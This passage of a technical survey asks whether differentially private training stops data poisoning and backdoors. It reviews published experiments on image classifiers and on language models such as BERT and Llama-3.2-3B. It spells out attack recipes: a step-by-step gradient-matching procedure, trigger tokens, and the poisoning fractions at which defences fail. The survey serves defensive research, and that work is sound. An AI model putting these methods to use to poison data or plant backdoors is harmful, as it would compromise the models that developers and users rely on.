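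1. Propose a limit on how much one changed value could affect the answer. The algorithm does this by dividing the possible answers into bins on a logarithmic scale.
2. Count how many values would have to change to push the answer into another bin, and add Laplace noise to this count.
3. If the noisy count is at most (ln N)² + 1, try again with bins shifted by half their width. If that fails too, give no answer.
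4. Otherwise, release the answer with random noise matched to the width of the bins.

Dwork and Lei prove that this algorithm is private with parameters 3ε and δ = N^(−ε ln N) for any data. To prove accuracy, they assume that the values are independent draws from one distribution whose density is positive at both quartiles. Under these assumptions, the algorithm almost always returns an estimate, which approaches the true interquartile range as N grows.

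This δ shrinks faster than any power of N, but not exponentially. Under Vadhan's rule, group privacy is trivial beyond ln(1/δ)/ε changes, so the guarantee covers at most (ln N)²/3 changes. For a million records, that is about 64, whereas pushing the interquartile range itself arbitrarily high takes changes to about a quarter of the data. The privacy guarantee obtained by making a robust estimator private in this way is therefore too weak to imply the original robustness.

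Asi and colleagues showed how to convert any robust estimator f into one that satisfies pure differential privacy. For each possible answer t, the converted estimator counts the fewest examples that would have to change for f to return t, or something very close to it. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε·count/2). If f is the median income in a town, the true median has a count of zero, while an answer of ten million has a count of nearly half the population, so it is extremely unlikely to be picked.

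Changing one example changes every count by at most 1. The weight of any answer then changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does the sum of all the weights, so no probability changes by more than a factor of e^ε. The result is accurate because f is robust, so answers far from the truth have high counts.

The theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution and a deterministic f whose answers lie within a known radius R. With probability 1 − β, f must stay within α of the truth even after an attacker changes any

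(2/ε) · (d·ln(R/α₀ + 1) + ln(1/β))

examples, where d is the number of quantities being estimated and α₀ ≤ α sets how close counts as "very close". The private version then has an error of at most 4α with probability at least 1 − 2β. The term with d is there because the number of wrong answers grows exponentially with the dimension, and together they could outweigh the right ones. With ε = 0.1, R = 100, α₀ = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶, f has to withstand 415 changes when d = 1 and about 138,000 when d = 1,000.

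Asi and colleagues combine the two directions into an equivalence for estimating a single bounded quantity. The smallest error any ε-private estimator can guarantee equals, up to a constant factor, the smallest error any estimator can guarantee when an attacker changes about ln(N)/ε of the N examples. The result assumes that ε is much larger than ln(N)/N, that the error without privacy or an attacker shrinks no faster than some power of 1/N, and that the smallest error under attack varies continuously with the allowed failure probability. Its failure probabilities are only polynomially small, so it applies when the number of bad examples grows logarithmically with the size of the dataset, not when they make up a constant fraction of it.

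Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022) independently found the same conversion in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*. Their pure-privacy version also needs a bounded range of answers. With δ above zero, they can drop the bound, but the privacy proof then relies on f being stable on every dataset it does not reject.

The conversion is far too slow if carried out literally, because it searches over all possible datasets. Hopkins and colleagues made it run in polynomial time for some problems, including estimating the mean of a distribution with light tails and known covariance. Their algorithm has pure ε-differential privacy, and when an attacker corrupts a fraction η of the data, up to some fixed constant, its error grows roughly in proportion to η. It can achieve a failure probability as low as e^(−d) without substantially more data. They note that most earlier fast private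 estimators fail too often for the theorem of Georgiev and Hopkins to give them robustness to a constant fraction of bad data. In a 2024 revision, they cite two later papers with efficient private mean estimators for unknown covariance, which need a number of examples almost proportional to d and rely on a different notion of stability.

### Why DP-SGD falls outside these results

For a neural network, β is the probability that a newly trained model gets a particular input wrong. Its average over the test inputs is the expected test error. A private network with 95% average accuracy therefore has an average β of 5%. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, changing three training examples is enough to make the bound on that average error vacuous.

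Some inputs are much easier than average, but withstanding a constant fraction of bad data requires a very small β. With the CIFAR-10 settings used for the certificates, where μ is about 0.048, withstanding changes to 1% of the 50,000 images would require a β of about 10⁻¹²⁷. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a more typical level for deep learning, β would have to be about 10^(−151,000). Such values are too small to confirm by training any feasible number of models, whereas the survey's β can be calculated from the formula for the noise.

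On some inputs, a private algorithm cannot have a tiny β. Suppose the correct label of an unusual photograph depends on 20 training images, and replacing them would make a different label correct. If a purely ε-differentially private algorithm learns the new label from the altered data at least half the time, it must also give that label, which is then wrong, on the original data with probability at least ½e^(−20ε). At ε = 0.1 this is 6.8%, however many other images the dataset contains. The survey avoids this problem because every record counts equally towards one answer, and the number of records needed to change that answer grows with N.

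DP-SGD also has δ above zero. Gaussian accounting removes much of that disadvantage, but DP-SGD's certified counts remain small. The conversion from robust estimators cannot easily replace DP-SGD either. With the same values as before, a model with a million parameters would need a starting estimator that withstands about 138 million changed examples.

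## Do clipping and noise stop targeted and indiscriminate poisoning in practice?

The guarantees in the previous sections usually cover a handful of poisoned examples, or a few dozen if the noise is heavy. Clipping and noise still limit the influence of each example when there are more than that, and researchers have tested them against real attacks. Among attacks without triggers, DP-SGD has done well against a single poisoned example, but defending against hundreds of images designed to work together has required so much noise that the model became much less accurate.

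### How poisoned gradients differ from clean ones

Hong and colleagues based gradient shaping on their finding that poisoned gradients are longer than clean ones and point in different directions. For each pass through the FashionMNIST data, they averaged the clean and poisoned examples' gradients separately, then divided the length of the poisoned average by that of the clean average. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

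One experiment trained a linear classifier from scratch to tell dresses from coats, with the 100 blended dress pictures mentioned earlier as poisons. Another used the same poisons to retrain a small neural network that had already learned all ten kinds of clothing. In both cases the cosine similarity was below zero, so the poisons were undoing what the model learned from the clean data. In the retraining experiment, the similarity moved towards −1 as the researchers made the coat more visible in each dress picture.

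When they retrained the network with white-square backdoor images instead, the poisoned gradients were much longer at first, but the difference faded as the network learned the square. A trigger adds a new feature and contradicts little in the clean data, so the model can learn both the trigger and the clean data.

The comparison of averages may exaggerate how unusual any one poisoned example is, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If 100 clean gradients of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about 0.1, whereas 100 identical poisoned gradients of length 1 have an average of length 1. The poisoned average is then about ten times as long, although no poisoned gradient is longer than a clean one. DP-SGD clips each gradient separately, so clipping would not reduce this difference.

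### Attacks on overall accuracy

Hong and colleagues tested indiscriminate poisoning only on logistic regression, because such attacks had hardly worked on neural networks. One earlier attempt had lowered a network's accuracy by less than 1%. They again used the dress and coat pictures, adding up to 4,320 poisons to 10,800 clean images. They trained with DP-Adam, which applies the clipping and noise of DP-SGD to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. They measured damage as the share of the clean model's accuracy that poisoning removed.

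With 4,320 randomly mislabelled images, an ordinary model lost 2.8% of its accuracy. A model trained with gradient clipping (C = 4) and no noise lost 1.1%, and adding noise brought no further benefit. Clipping more than halved the damage, but this attack did little harm to begin with. Training without noise has no finite ε, so the clipped model had no privacy guarantee.

A stronger attack, devised by Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues, reduced the ordinary model's accuracy by 17.8%. With clipping at C = 2 the drop grew to 21.7%, and none of the noise levels helped. The attack used 4,320 poisons, made up of 3,970 copies of one coat picture and 350 copies of two dress pictures. Identical pictures with identical labels have identical gradients, so clipping shortens them all equally and their sum keeps the direction the attacker wants. The classifier fitted the poisons first, classifying more than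 90% of them as the attacker intended but fewer than 80% of the clean training images correctly. With random mislabelling, by contrast, it learned fewer than 30% of the false labels.

Hong and colleagues call the Steinhardt attack unrealistic, and a simple search for duplicates would expose it. But any large group of poisons whose gradients point in the same direction can exploit the same weakness, even if none of them are duplicates.

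### A single poisoned example

Hong and colleagues tested targeted poisoning with the feature-collision attack, in which the attacker alters an example until the model represents it much like the target. They trained each model on clean data for 100 passes, then retrained it for 50 passes with one poisoned example added. This is closer to fine-tuning than to training from scratch, and it favours the attacker, who knows the trained model's weights.

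The scoring also favoured the attacker, who had up to 100 candidate poisons for each target. An attack counted as a success if any one candidate, used alone, caused the target to be misclassified at any point during retraining while overall accuracy stayed nearly unchanged.

Without DP-SGD, the attack succeeded against 50% of targets on CIFAR-10 and 46.6% on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records that the model sorts into 100 types of customer. The next table gives results with both clipping and noise.

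| Dataset and model | C | σ | Attack success | Accuracy lost to DP-SGD | Approximate ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 4 | 0.01 | 9.0% | under 10% | over 200,000 |
| FashionMNIST, small neural network | 2 | 0.8 | 0% | under 10% | 2 to 3 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.1 | 0.4 | 21.2% | 15% | well above 10 |

The accuracy losses are relative to the ordinary model's accuracy. Hong and colleagues did not calculate ε, so the ε values in the table are estimates for the 50 retraining passes at δ = 10⁻⁵, assuming randomly drawn batches and noise with standard deviation σC.

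On Purchase-100, DP-SGD cut the attack's success by about four fifths, even though its privacy guarantee was too weak to be useful. At σ = 0.01, the largest shift one record can cause is 100 times the standard deviation of the noise, which adds about 5,000 to the privacy loss each time the record enters a batch. The FashionMNIST setting would have given a reasonable guarantee, but even there, an ε of 3 allows one poisoned example to raise a 1% chance of misclassification to about 20%. The measured result of zero is therefore far better than the proof guarantees.

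In a variation on Purchase-100, Hong and colleagues used private training for only one of the two stages. The attack succeeded against 17.8% of targets when ordinary training was followed by private retraining on the poisoned data, and against 16.7% when private training was followed by ordinary retraining. The second result is surprising because nothing clipped the poisoned gradients. They suggest that the privately trained model made more confident decisions near the boundary between classes, so the poison had to move it further. They base this on a toy dataset with two features, which is thin evidence. Still, limiting the poisoned gradient cannot fully explain the protection they measured.

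### Many poisoned examples

An attacker who can add several poisoned records on Purchase-100 is much harder to stop. Clipping alone left the success rate above 94%, though with C = 0.1 the attacker needed 5.4 records on average instead of about one. Adding noise stopped most attacks but made the models much less accurate. With C = 4 and σ = 0.4, the attack on logistic regression succeeded only 7.1% of the time and needed 27.5 records on average, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy. With σ = 1, no attack on a small neural network succeeded, but the network lost 61% of its accuracy. That setting corresponds to an ε of a little over 4, which many developers would consider ordinary.

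Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to how poisons combine. Clipping limits each poisoned gradient separately, so several poisons in a batch can still add up to a large contribution. Noise disturbs their combined direction, but DP-SGD adds the same amount throughout training while the clean gradients shrink, so the noise harms useful learning more in the later stages. They propose scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous pass. They did not test this, and they note that it would remove the privacy guarantee.

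### Why gradient matching is harder to stop

The feature-collision attack depends on a model that has already learned its task. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) found that the feature-collision objective succeeded only 1.25% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The paper's own attack, gradient matching, succeeded 90% of the time in the same setting.

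1. Take a clean, fully trained model. It doesn't have to be the victim's.
2. Calculate the gradient that the target image would produce if it carried the attacker's label.
3. Choose some training images that already have that label, such as 500 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10.
4. Adjust their pixels, by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels, so that the sum of their gradients points in the same direction as the target's gradient.

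The attacker repeats the adjustment for 250 steps from each of eight random starting points and keeps the best result. The attacker also applies random crops and flips during this process, which makes the poisons work even if the victim augments the training images in the same way.

Step 4 maximizes cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length. Geiping and colleagues chose this measure because gradient lengths change so much during training that an attacker could not match them throughout. When they tried to match length as well as direction, the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 61%. The attack therefore does not need unusually long gradients, and clipping a single gradient never changes its direction.

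Small poisoned gradients can have a large effect because they add up over thousands of steps. Suppose the victim makes 40 passes over 50,000 examples in batches of 128, which takes 15,625 steps. If 500 of the examples are poisoned, a batch contains 1.28 poisons on average. If each poisoned gradient has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the attacker's direction, the poisons shift the batch average by about 0.001 in that direction at each step. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate is ten times as large, so it hides the shift in any single step. But over all the steps, the shifts add up to about 16, while the independent noise adds up to only about 1.25. Raising the noise to 0.05 brings its total to about 6. This calculation leaves out changes in the learning rate and the clean gradients, which push in the opposite direction, but it shows why the noise has to be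 heavy to interfere with the poisoning.

Geiping and colleagues measured this effect in a real training run. The average batch gradient soon pointed away from the attacker's goal when the data was clean, but stayed slightly aligned with it throughout when the data was poisoned. They also prove that if the alignment stays positive and the steps are small enough, every step of ordinary training reduces the attacker's loss.

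In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for the smallest group of poisons that could make the attack succeed. When the victim trained from scratch, about 8% of the 500 poisons, or roughly 40, were enough on their own, and the attack failed without them. The gradients of these effective poisons grew more similar to the target's during training, but after a few passes over the data they were very different from one another.

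Both observations can be true in a space with millions of dimensions. For example, 40 gradients of equal length could each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the target's gradient, with their remaining components all at right angles to one another. Any two of them would have a similarity of only 0.09. But when they are added together, the shared component grows 40-fold and the rest only about sixfold, so the sum has a similarity of 0.89 to the target's gradient. A defender who examines the gradients one at a time or in pairs may see little agreement, even though their sum points largely in the direction the attacker wants.

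Small changes to the poisoned images can break the attack. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) explains that an attacker who may alter an image only slightly has to find a nearby point where the loss changes sharply, because a tiny alteration can redirect the gradient only there. Not every image has such a point, which would explain why so few poisons are effective. Moving a poisoned image slightly away from that point changes its gradient again. DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients rather than the images, so it does not exploit this weakness directly.

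### DP-SGD's record against gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues tested noisy training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, poisoning 1% of the images. They fixed the clipping norm at 1 and raised the noise. Attack success fell below 15% only after accuracy on clean images had dropped by more than 20 percentage points, from about 92%.

Later papers repeated the comparison, using DP-SGD as a baseline for other defences. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) let the attacker change pixels by up to 16 levels and averaged over 20 runs. Yang and colleagues used a weaker attack, limited to changes of 8 levels, and tested 100 poisoned datasets. In both papers the attacker poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and the victim trained a ResNet-18 from scratch.

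| Test | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, DP-SGD | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 levels, noise 0.01 | 90% | 77% | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| Up to 16 levels, noise 0.05 | 90% | 1% | 92.1% | 81.6% |
| Up to 8 levels, 40 passes | 25% | 2% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Up to 8 levels, 200 passes | 45% | 2% | 95.0% | 80.7% |

Light noise lowered accuracy by less than one point and left the attack mostly intact. Five times as much noise stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by more than ten points. *Witches' Brew* reports about twice that loss, perhaps because it also considers an attacker who anticipates the noise, and stopping such an attacker takes more noise.

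*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), published by the same research group a few months later, reports that gradient matching succeeded 86.25% of the time at noise 0.01, compared with 77% in the earlier paper. Light noise was a poor defence in both papers, and the nine-point difference could easily be chance, since each figure comes from only about 20 trials.

Longer training raised the attack's success rate against ordinary models from 25% to 45%, but did not make it more effective against models trained with DP-SGD. It also narrowed the accuracy gap between the two kinds of model from 22 points to 14, so short training runs may overstate how much DP-SGD reduces accuracy.

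Success rates of 1% or 2% are about as low as possible at these accuracies. A model that is 80.7% accurate misclassifies 19.3% of images. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns the attacker's chosen label to about 2.1% of images even without poisoning. The heavier noise therefore appears to have removed the attack's effect completely.

In the test with 200 passes, ordinary training misclassified about 5 of every 100 clean images and DP-SGD misclassified 19, so the defender accepted about 14 extra mistakes per 100 images to protect one image that the attacker had chosen. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the target. An airport might care a great deal about recognizing one smuggler's suitcase, but its scanner also has to work on everyone else's luggage. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports a better trade-off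 than DP-SGD's for a method that generates poisons during training so that the model learns to resist them.

### Were these tests of DP-SGD?

*Witches' Brew* and *DP-InstaHide* clipped the average gradient of each batch, whereas DP-SGD, as Abadi and colleagues defined it, clips the gradient of each example. *DP-InstaHide* explains that a standard ResNet-18 cannot use per-example clipping because batch normalization mixes information between the images in a batch. Yang and colleagues may also have clipped the batch average. They used a ResNet-18 too, and their private training took only about 6% longer than ordinary training, although computing a separate gradient for every example normally takes much more time.

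When only the batch average is clipped to length 1, a single extreme example could in the worst case reverse the average, shifting it by 2. Clipping each example's gradient to the same norm would limit that shift to 1/128 with batches of 128. If the noise level of 0.05 is the standard deviation in each coordinate of the average, the worst shift under batch clipping is 40 times that standard deviation, and the training has no useful privacy guarantee.

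With per-example clipping, the same noise would correspond to σ = 6.4. Over 40 passes that gives μ ≈ 0.05 and an ε below 0.2, which is very strong privacy for a neural network. A vote with a 99% majority would withstand 46 additions or removals. Altering 500 images counts as 1,000 such changes, so the guarantee would not cover gradient matching. Per-example clipping might well stop the attack anyway, as the batch-clipped version did, but it also changes what the model learns from clean data, so the accuracies in the table may not apply.

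The later comparisons, published between 2020 and 2022, tested private training only against gradient matching, and only on CIFAR-10. None repeated Hong and colleagues' tests of mislabelled data or single poisons, which used models much smaller than a ResNet-18. Gradient matching also works on ImageNet, where Geiping and colleagues compromised a ResNet-18 in 80% of attempts by altering 0.05% of the more than one million photographs. They did not test private training as a defence there, and they remark that training a private ImageNet model is harder still.

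## Does private training stop backdoors in practice?

In most published tests, private training has stopped backdoors when the attacker controlled a few tenths of a percent of the training data. When the attacker controlled 5%, results have ranged from complete protection to none.

### Why a trigger is hard to suppress

Every poisoned example in a backdoor attack contains the same trigger, usually with the same false label. Their gradients therefore share a component that ties the trigger to the label, and this component adds up across examples even after clipping. If 5% of the data is poisoned, a typical batch of 100 contains five poisoned examples, which together can move the average gradient by C/20 in the same direction at every step, where C is the clipping threshold. If only 0.1% is poisoned, about nine in ten batches contain no poisoned examples.

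As the white-square experiment suggested, a trigger also contradicts little in the clean data, unlike a false label on an ordinary photograph. Clipping makes the model learn the trigger more slowly, but longer training can make up for that.

Because the attacker also controls the test input, they can use a trigger conspicuous enough for the model to learn from few examples. The certificates that cover triggers apply only to faint ones, so defenders have to rely on experiments for triggers such as a solid patch or an inserted word. The experiments below all use centralized rather than federated training.

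### Using private training to find the poisons

Private models are known to learn common patterns well and rare examples badly. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, proposed using this weakness to detect poisoned training data. A poisoned example should still have a high loss after training, so the defender can rank the training set by loss and look for poisoned examples at the top.

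They support this with a theorem. Let t be the amount by which an ideal model's loss on an outlier exceeds its average loss, with losses between 0 and 1. After private training on N clean examples and k outliers, the expected gap is at least

t − 2·[ξ + (e^ε − 1 + δ)·√(N·ln(2/β)/2) + e^(kε) − 1 + k·e^(kε)·δ]

with probability 1 − β. Here ξ measures how far the private model's expected loss can differ from the ideal model's. Making ε smaller increases ξ because the noise harms learning, but it reduces the other terms in the bracket. The best ε is therefore neither very large nor very small, and it falls as the number of outliers rises.

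The theorem explains the trade-off but gives no guarantee at realistic settings. With 60,000 examples, 300 poisons and 95% confidence, the bound is above zero only if ε is below about 0.0007, even if ξ and δ are zero. The theorem also assumes that training approaches the ideal model as the data grows, and Du and colleagues could check this assumption for neural networks only by experiment.

The trade-off did appear in an experiment that mixed pictures of letters into MNIST's handwritten digits and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Detection was scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 if every letter has a higher loss than every digit. When letters made up 10% of the data, noise with σ = 10 raised the score from 72 to 97. When they made up 0.1%, the same noise lowered it from 99.9 to 90.

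For the backdoor test, the researchers inverted four pixels in the bottom-right corner of some digits and raised each of their labels by one, so a 3 with the trigger was labeled "4". The table compares ordinary training of a small convolutional network with DP-SGD at C = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Poisoned images | Training | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (0.5%) | Ordinary | 47.9% | 98.9% | 73 |
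| 300 (0.5%) | DP-SGD | 0.3% | 97.6% | 92 |
| 600 (1%) | Ordinary | 97.1% | 99.0% | 27 |
| 600 (1%) | DP-SGD | 0.3% | 97.7% | 95 |
| 3,000 (5%) | Ordinary | 98.1% | 99.1% | 15 |
| 3,000 (5%) | DP-SGD | 0.4% | 97.3% | 95 |

An ordinary model that has learned the trigger fits the poisoned images almost as well as the clean ones, so ranking images by loss no longer separates them. The DP-SGD model never learned the trigger, and the poisoned images had noticeably higher loss at every poisoning fraction. A defender could delete the images with the highest loss under the DP-SGD model and train an ordinary model on the rest. If this removed nine tenths of 600 poisoned images, the remaining 60 would be 0.1% of the data. Even at 0.5%, ordinary training learned the backdoor only about half the time.

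Du and colleagues report no ε for these tests. With 60 passes and random batches of 200, σ = 0.1 would give an ε above 2,000, so the privacy guarantee cannot explain the result. Clipping without noise did about as well. At σ = 0.5, where ε would still be above 10, attack success also stayed below 0.5% for every clipping norm they tried between 0.5 and 3.

This backdoor may be unusually easy to suppress. The trigger maps each digit to a different label, so the model has to learn ten separate rules, each from a tenth of the poisoned examples, and the poisoned gradients are less aligned than they would be with a single target label.

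### Trigger phrases in text

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, used the phrase "differential privacy" as a trigger. They added it to the start of a few training texts from one class and gave those texts the label of another. They tested the attack on IMDb film reviews, DBPedia encyclopedia entries and TREC questions. Their score was how often the model gave the attacker's label to texts with the trigger, minus how often it gave that label to the same texts without the trigger, so it can be slightly negative.

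The next table shows attack success followed by clean accuracy for BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters and the largest of the three classifiers tested.

| Dataset | Poisoned texts | Ordinary training | Clipping and noise | Clipping alone, C = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 100 (0.4%) | 90.7% / 88.2% | 33.9% / 86.8% | −0.9% / 84.8% |
| DBPedia | 500 (0.09%) | 75.1% / 95.6% | 44.5% / 99.2% | −0.2% / 99.2% |
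| TREC | 25 (0.46%) | 100% / 95.8% | 30.8% / 87.4% | 100% / 95.4% |

The combined runs used weaker clipping than the runs in the last column on IMDb and DBPedia, and stronger clipping on TREC. Xu and colleagues do not report ε, but it would probably be above 1,000 in every case, because the noise multipliers were only 0.005 on IMDb and DBPedia and 0.1 on TREC.

Accuracy on DBPedia probably rose only because the ordinary run happened to have unusually low accuracy. BERT's results with C = 0.1, 99.0% accuracy and a 99.6% attack success rate, look like a more representative baseline.

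Protection could appear suddenly as the settings changed. On DBPedia, clipping BERT's gradients at C = 10⁻⁴ left attack success at 99.4%, while clipping at 10⁻⁵ removed it. Accuracy only fell from 99.3% to 99.2%, so a defender who does not know the trigger, and therefore sees only accuracy, cannot tell whether the clipping is strong enough.

TREC was much harder to defend, although it had the fewest poisons and about the same poison fraction as IMDb. Clipping alone reduced attack success against BERT to 16% only when accuracy had fallen to 62%. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because TREC's texts are short. A TREC question averages 11 words, compared with 67 for a DBPedia entry and 292 for a film review, so a two-word trigger makes up much more of the input.

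They also searched for the words that most misled a trained model, such as "unfunny" repeated three times, and used them as triggers. For a convolutional network, strong clipping stopped these attacks on IMDb, where accuracy fell by about five points, and on DBPedia, where it fell by about two. On TREC, clipping again destroyed most of the accuracy before it stopped the attack.

### Voting teachers and noisy labels

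In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) compared DP-SGD with three other private training methods: PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) and two that protect only the labels.

*PATE* comes from *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016). The version that Razmi and colleagues tested works as follows.

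1. Split the private data into separate parts and train an ordinary "teacher" model on each.
2. Show the teachers unlabelled public examples and count their votes for each class.
3. Add noise to the counts, and discard any example whose leading class falls below a threshold.
4. Add fresh noise to the counts for the remaining examples, and label each with the class that then leads.
5. Train a "student" model on these labelled examples and release only the student.

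*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) explains that when almost all teachers agree, the label does not depend on what any one of them learned.

Label differential privacy (label-DP) requires training to give similar results when one example's label changes, and treats everything else about the example as public. One method, ALIBI, adds noise to all the labels once and then uses the model's predictions to estimate the true labels during training. Another, LP-2ST, trains a first model on part of the data with randomized labels. It then randomizes the remaining labels, choosing only among classes to which the first model gives high probability.

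Razmi and colleagues put a four-by-four patch on half of the images in one class and relabelled them as another class. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set. They retrained only the final layers of a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. Without a defence, the model was 91.2% accurate and the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time.

At this strength, no private method combined full protection with high accuracy. LP-2ST at a label ε of 1 reduced attack success to 39%, with 78% accuracy. DP-SGD did best at ε = 0.5. ALIBI lowered accuracy and attack success proportionally. PATE without noise, and therefore without a privacy guarantee, outperformed them all.

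A weaker attack was easier to stop. The researchers reduced the poisoned examples to a tenth of the class (1% of the training set) and looked for the largest ε at which each method kept attack success at 1% or less.

| Method | Largest ε | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.7% |
| ALIBI | 2 (labels only) | 89.5% |
| LP-2ST | 0.9 (labels only) | 79.9% |
| PATE | No finite ε | 85.0% |

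An ε of 2 for labels is a weaker privacy guarantee than an ε of 2 for whole examples, so the two kinds of ε are not comparable.

Razmi and colleagues attribute PATE's success to its voting, especially the threshold. Raising the threshold lowered attack success with little loss of accuracy. Adding noise to the votes also lowered attack success, but it drastically reduced accuracy. With 10,000 student examples, ε was still 4 at a high noise level.

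By default, 200 teachers shared 40,000 private images, about 2,000 of them poisoned. Poisons could therefore reach every teacher, whereas the certificates for partitioned data require enough teachers to be free of them. But each teacher saw only about ten triggered images among 200, probably too few to learn the trigger reliably. When the teachers voted on a triggered image, some chose its true class and others the attacker's, so the threshold excluded the image. The student's 10,000 public images came from the same training set and could also carry the trigger. An attacker who could not alter those images would have a harder task.

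Label-DP's guarantee applies even to an attacker who changes pixels, if the poisoned dataset is compared with one in which the triggered images have their correct labels. A model trained on the correctly labelled dataset would learn to ignore the trigger, and the attacker has to change k labels to turn that dataset into the poisoned one. With hundreds of labels changed, the group privacy bound is too loose to be useful, but noisy labels still weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. Label-DP puts no limit on clean-label poisons, because they need no false labels.

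The training curves support the reasoning of Du and colleagues. Without noise, the loss on triggered images soon fell below the loss on clean ones. At ε = 1, the loss on triggered images was higher than on clean ones for DP-SGD and LP-2ST, while the two losses stayed close for ALIBI. DP-SGD resisted the trigger best early in training, so Razmi and colleagues suggest stopping early.

They also found that the learning rate and the choice of optimizer changed how clipping affected the attack. They suspect that with a small learning rate, heavy noise and a small C, the model hardly learned ordinary images but still picked up the repetitive trigger. They believe differences in these settings explain why earlier studies disagreed, including that of Hong and colleagues, whose results against backdoors they describe as not promising.

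### Language models

Very little evidence exists for large language models. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) report the most direct test in *Amulet*. They note that none of the earlier studies they reviewed covers a backdoor in a large language model. They fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-3B to classify 67,349 film-review sentences as positive or negative. As the trigger, they inserted the meaningless token "cf" at a random position. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, and ran each setting five times.

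| Poisoned sentences | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, ε = 8 | Attack success, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.01%) | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

Ordinary training gave about 96% accuracy. Private training at ε = 8 lowered accuracy by less than two points and almost entirely stopped an otherwise successful attack with 67 poisoned examples. With 3,367 poisoned examples, it lowered accuracy slightly more and had almost no effect on the attack.

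Waheed and colleagues explain the pattern with the group privacy bound of Ma and colleagues, which weakens as the number of poisons grows. This explains the direction of the trend but not the number of poisons at which protection fades. The bound covers fewer than ten changes at either ε, but in the experiment protection was strong at 67 poisons and only about half gone at 673. They also argue, more convincingly, that a few dozen triggered sentences are outliers, while thousands of them form a group with a shared gradient direction.

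ONION, a defence that targets the trigger itself, did better against large attacks. It deletes words that a language model scores as out of place, both from the training data and from test inputs. It kept attack success between 6.8% and 8.3% at every poison fraction and lowered accuracy by about two points. But it relies on the trigger word, "cf", being out of place in a sentence, whereas DP-SGD does not depend on what the trigger looks like.

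*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tests private training against a related threat, the extraction of training data. Researchers planted repeated sequences in the fine-tuning data of four models. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, they could not extract the sequences from any model, however often they had repeated them. Clipping alone delayed extraction in some models but did not prevent it in any. Repetition alone therefore does not always defeat DP-SGD, although reproducing a whole sequence is harder to learn than attaching one label to one odd token.

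*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) tests DP-SGD against an attacker who poisons the training data to make secrets in other people's records easier to extract. On GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), DP-SGD prevented this only with so much noise that the model became unusable.

Private fine-tuning is also an inadequate defence against backdoors that enter through the model's code or the base model instead of the training data. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), DP-SGD at ε = 4 reduced an attack's success to zero but also removed more than half of the model's gain from fine-tuning. The attacker had written the model's code and could have switched the protection off. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) examines base models that already contain a backdoor for stealing fine-tuning data. Private fine-tuning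 substantially reduced the theft, but the paper calls it far from a practical defence because of its drawbacks.

There appears to be no published test of DP-SGD against a backdoor planted during pretraining. Several published attacks could serve as test cases. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 250 poisoned documents. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens to teach models a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appeared in the training data.

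### Where the protection fades

DP-SGD seems to stop working against a trigger that always leads to the same label when around 1% of the training data is poisoned. On Llama, poisoning 1% of the data got past DP-SGD about half the time. On CIFAR-10, DP-SGD at ε = 2 still stopped an attack that poisoned 1% of the data, perhaps because the attacker's patch had to work together with the appearance of one class.

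The share of poisoned data that DP-SGD can withstand differed widely between MNIST and TREC. It withstood 5% on MNIST, where the trigger was four pixels and its meaning depended on the digit. On TREC, less than 0.5% defeated every setting that kept the classifier accurate. How easily a model can learn the trigger seems to matter as much as the number of poisoned examples.

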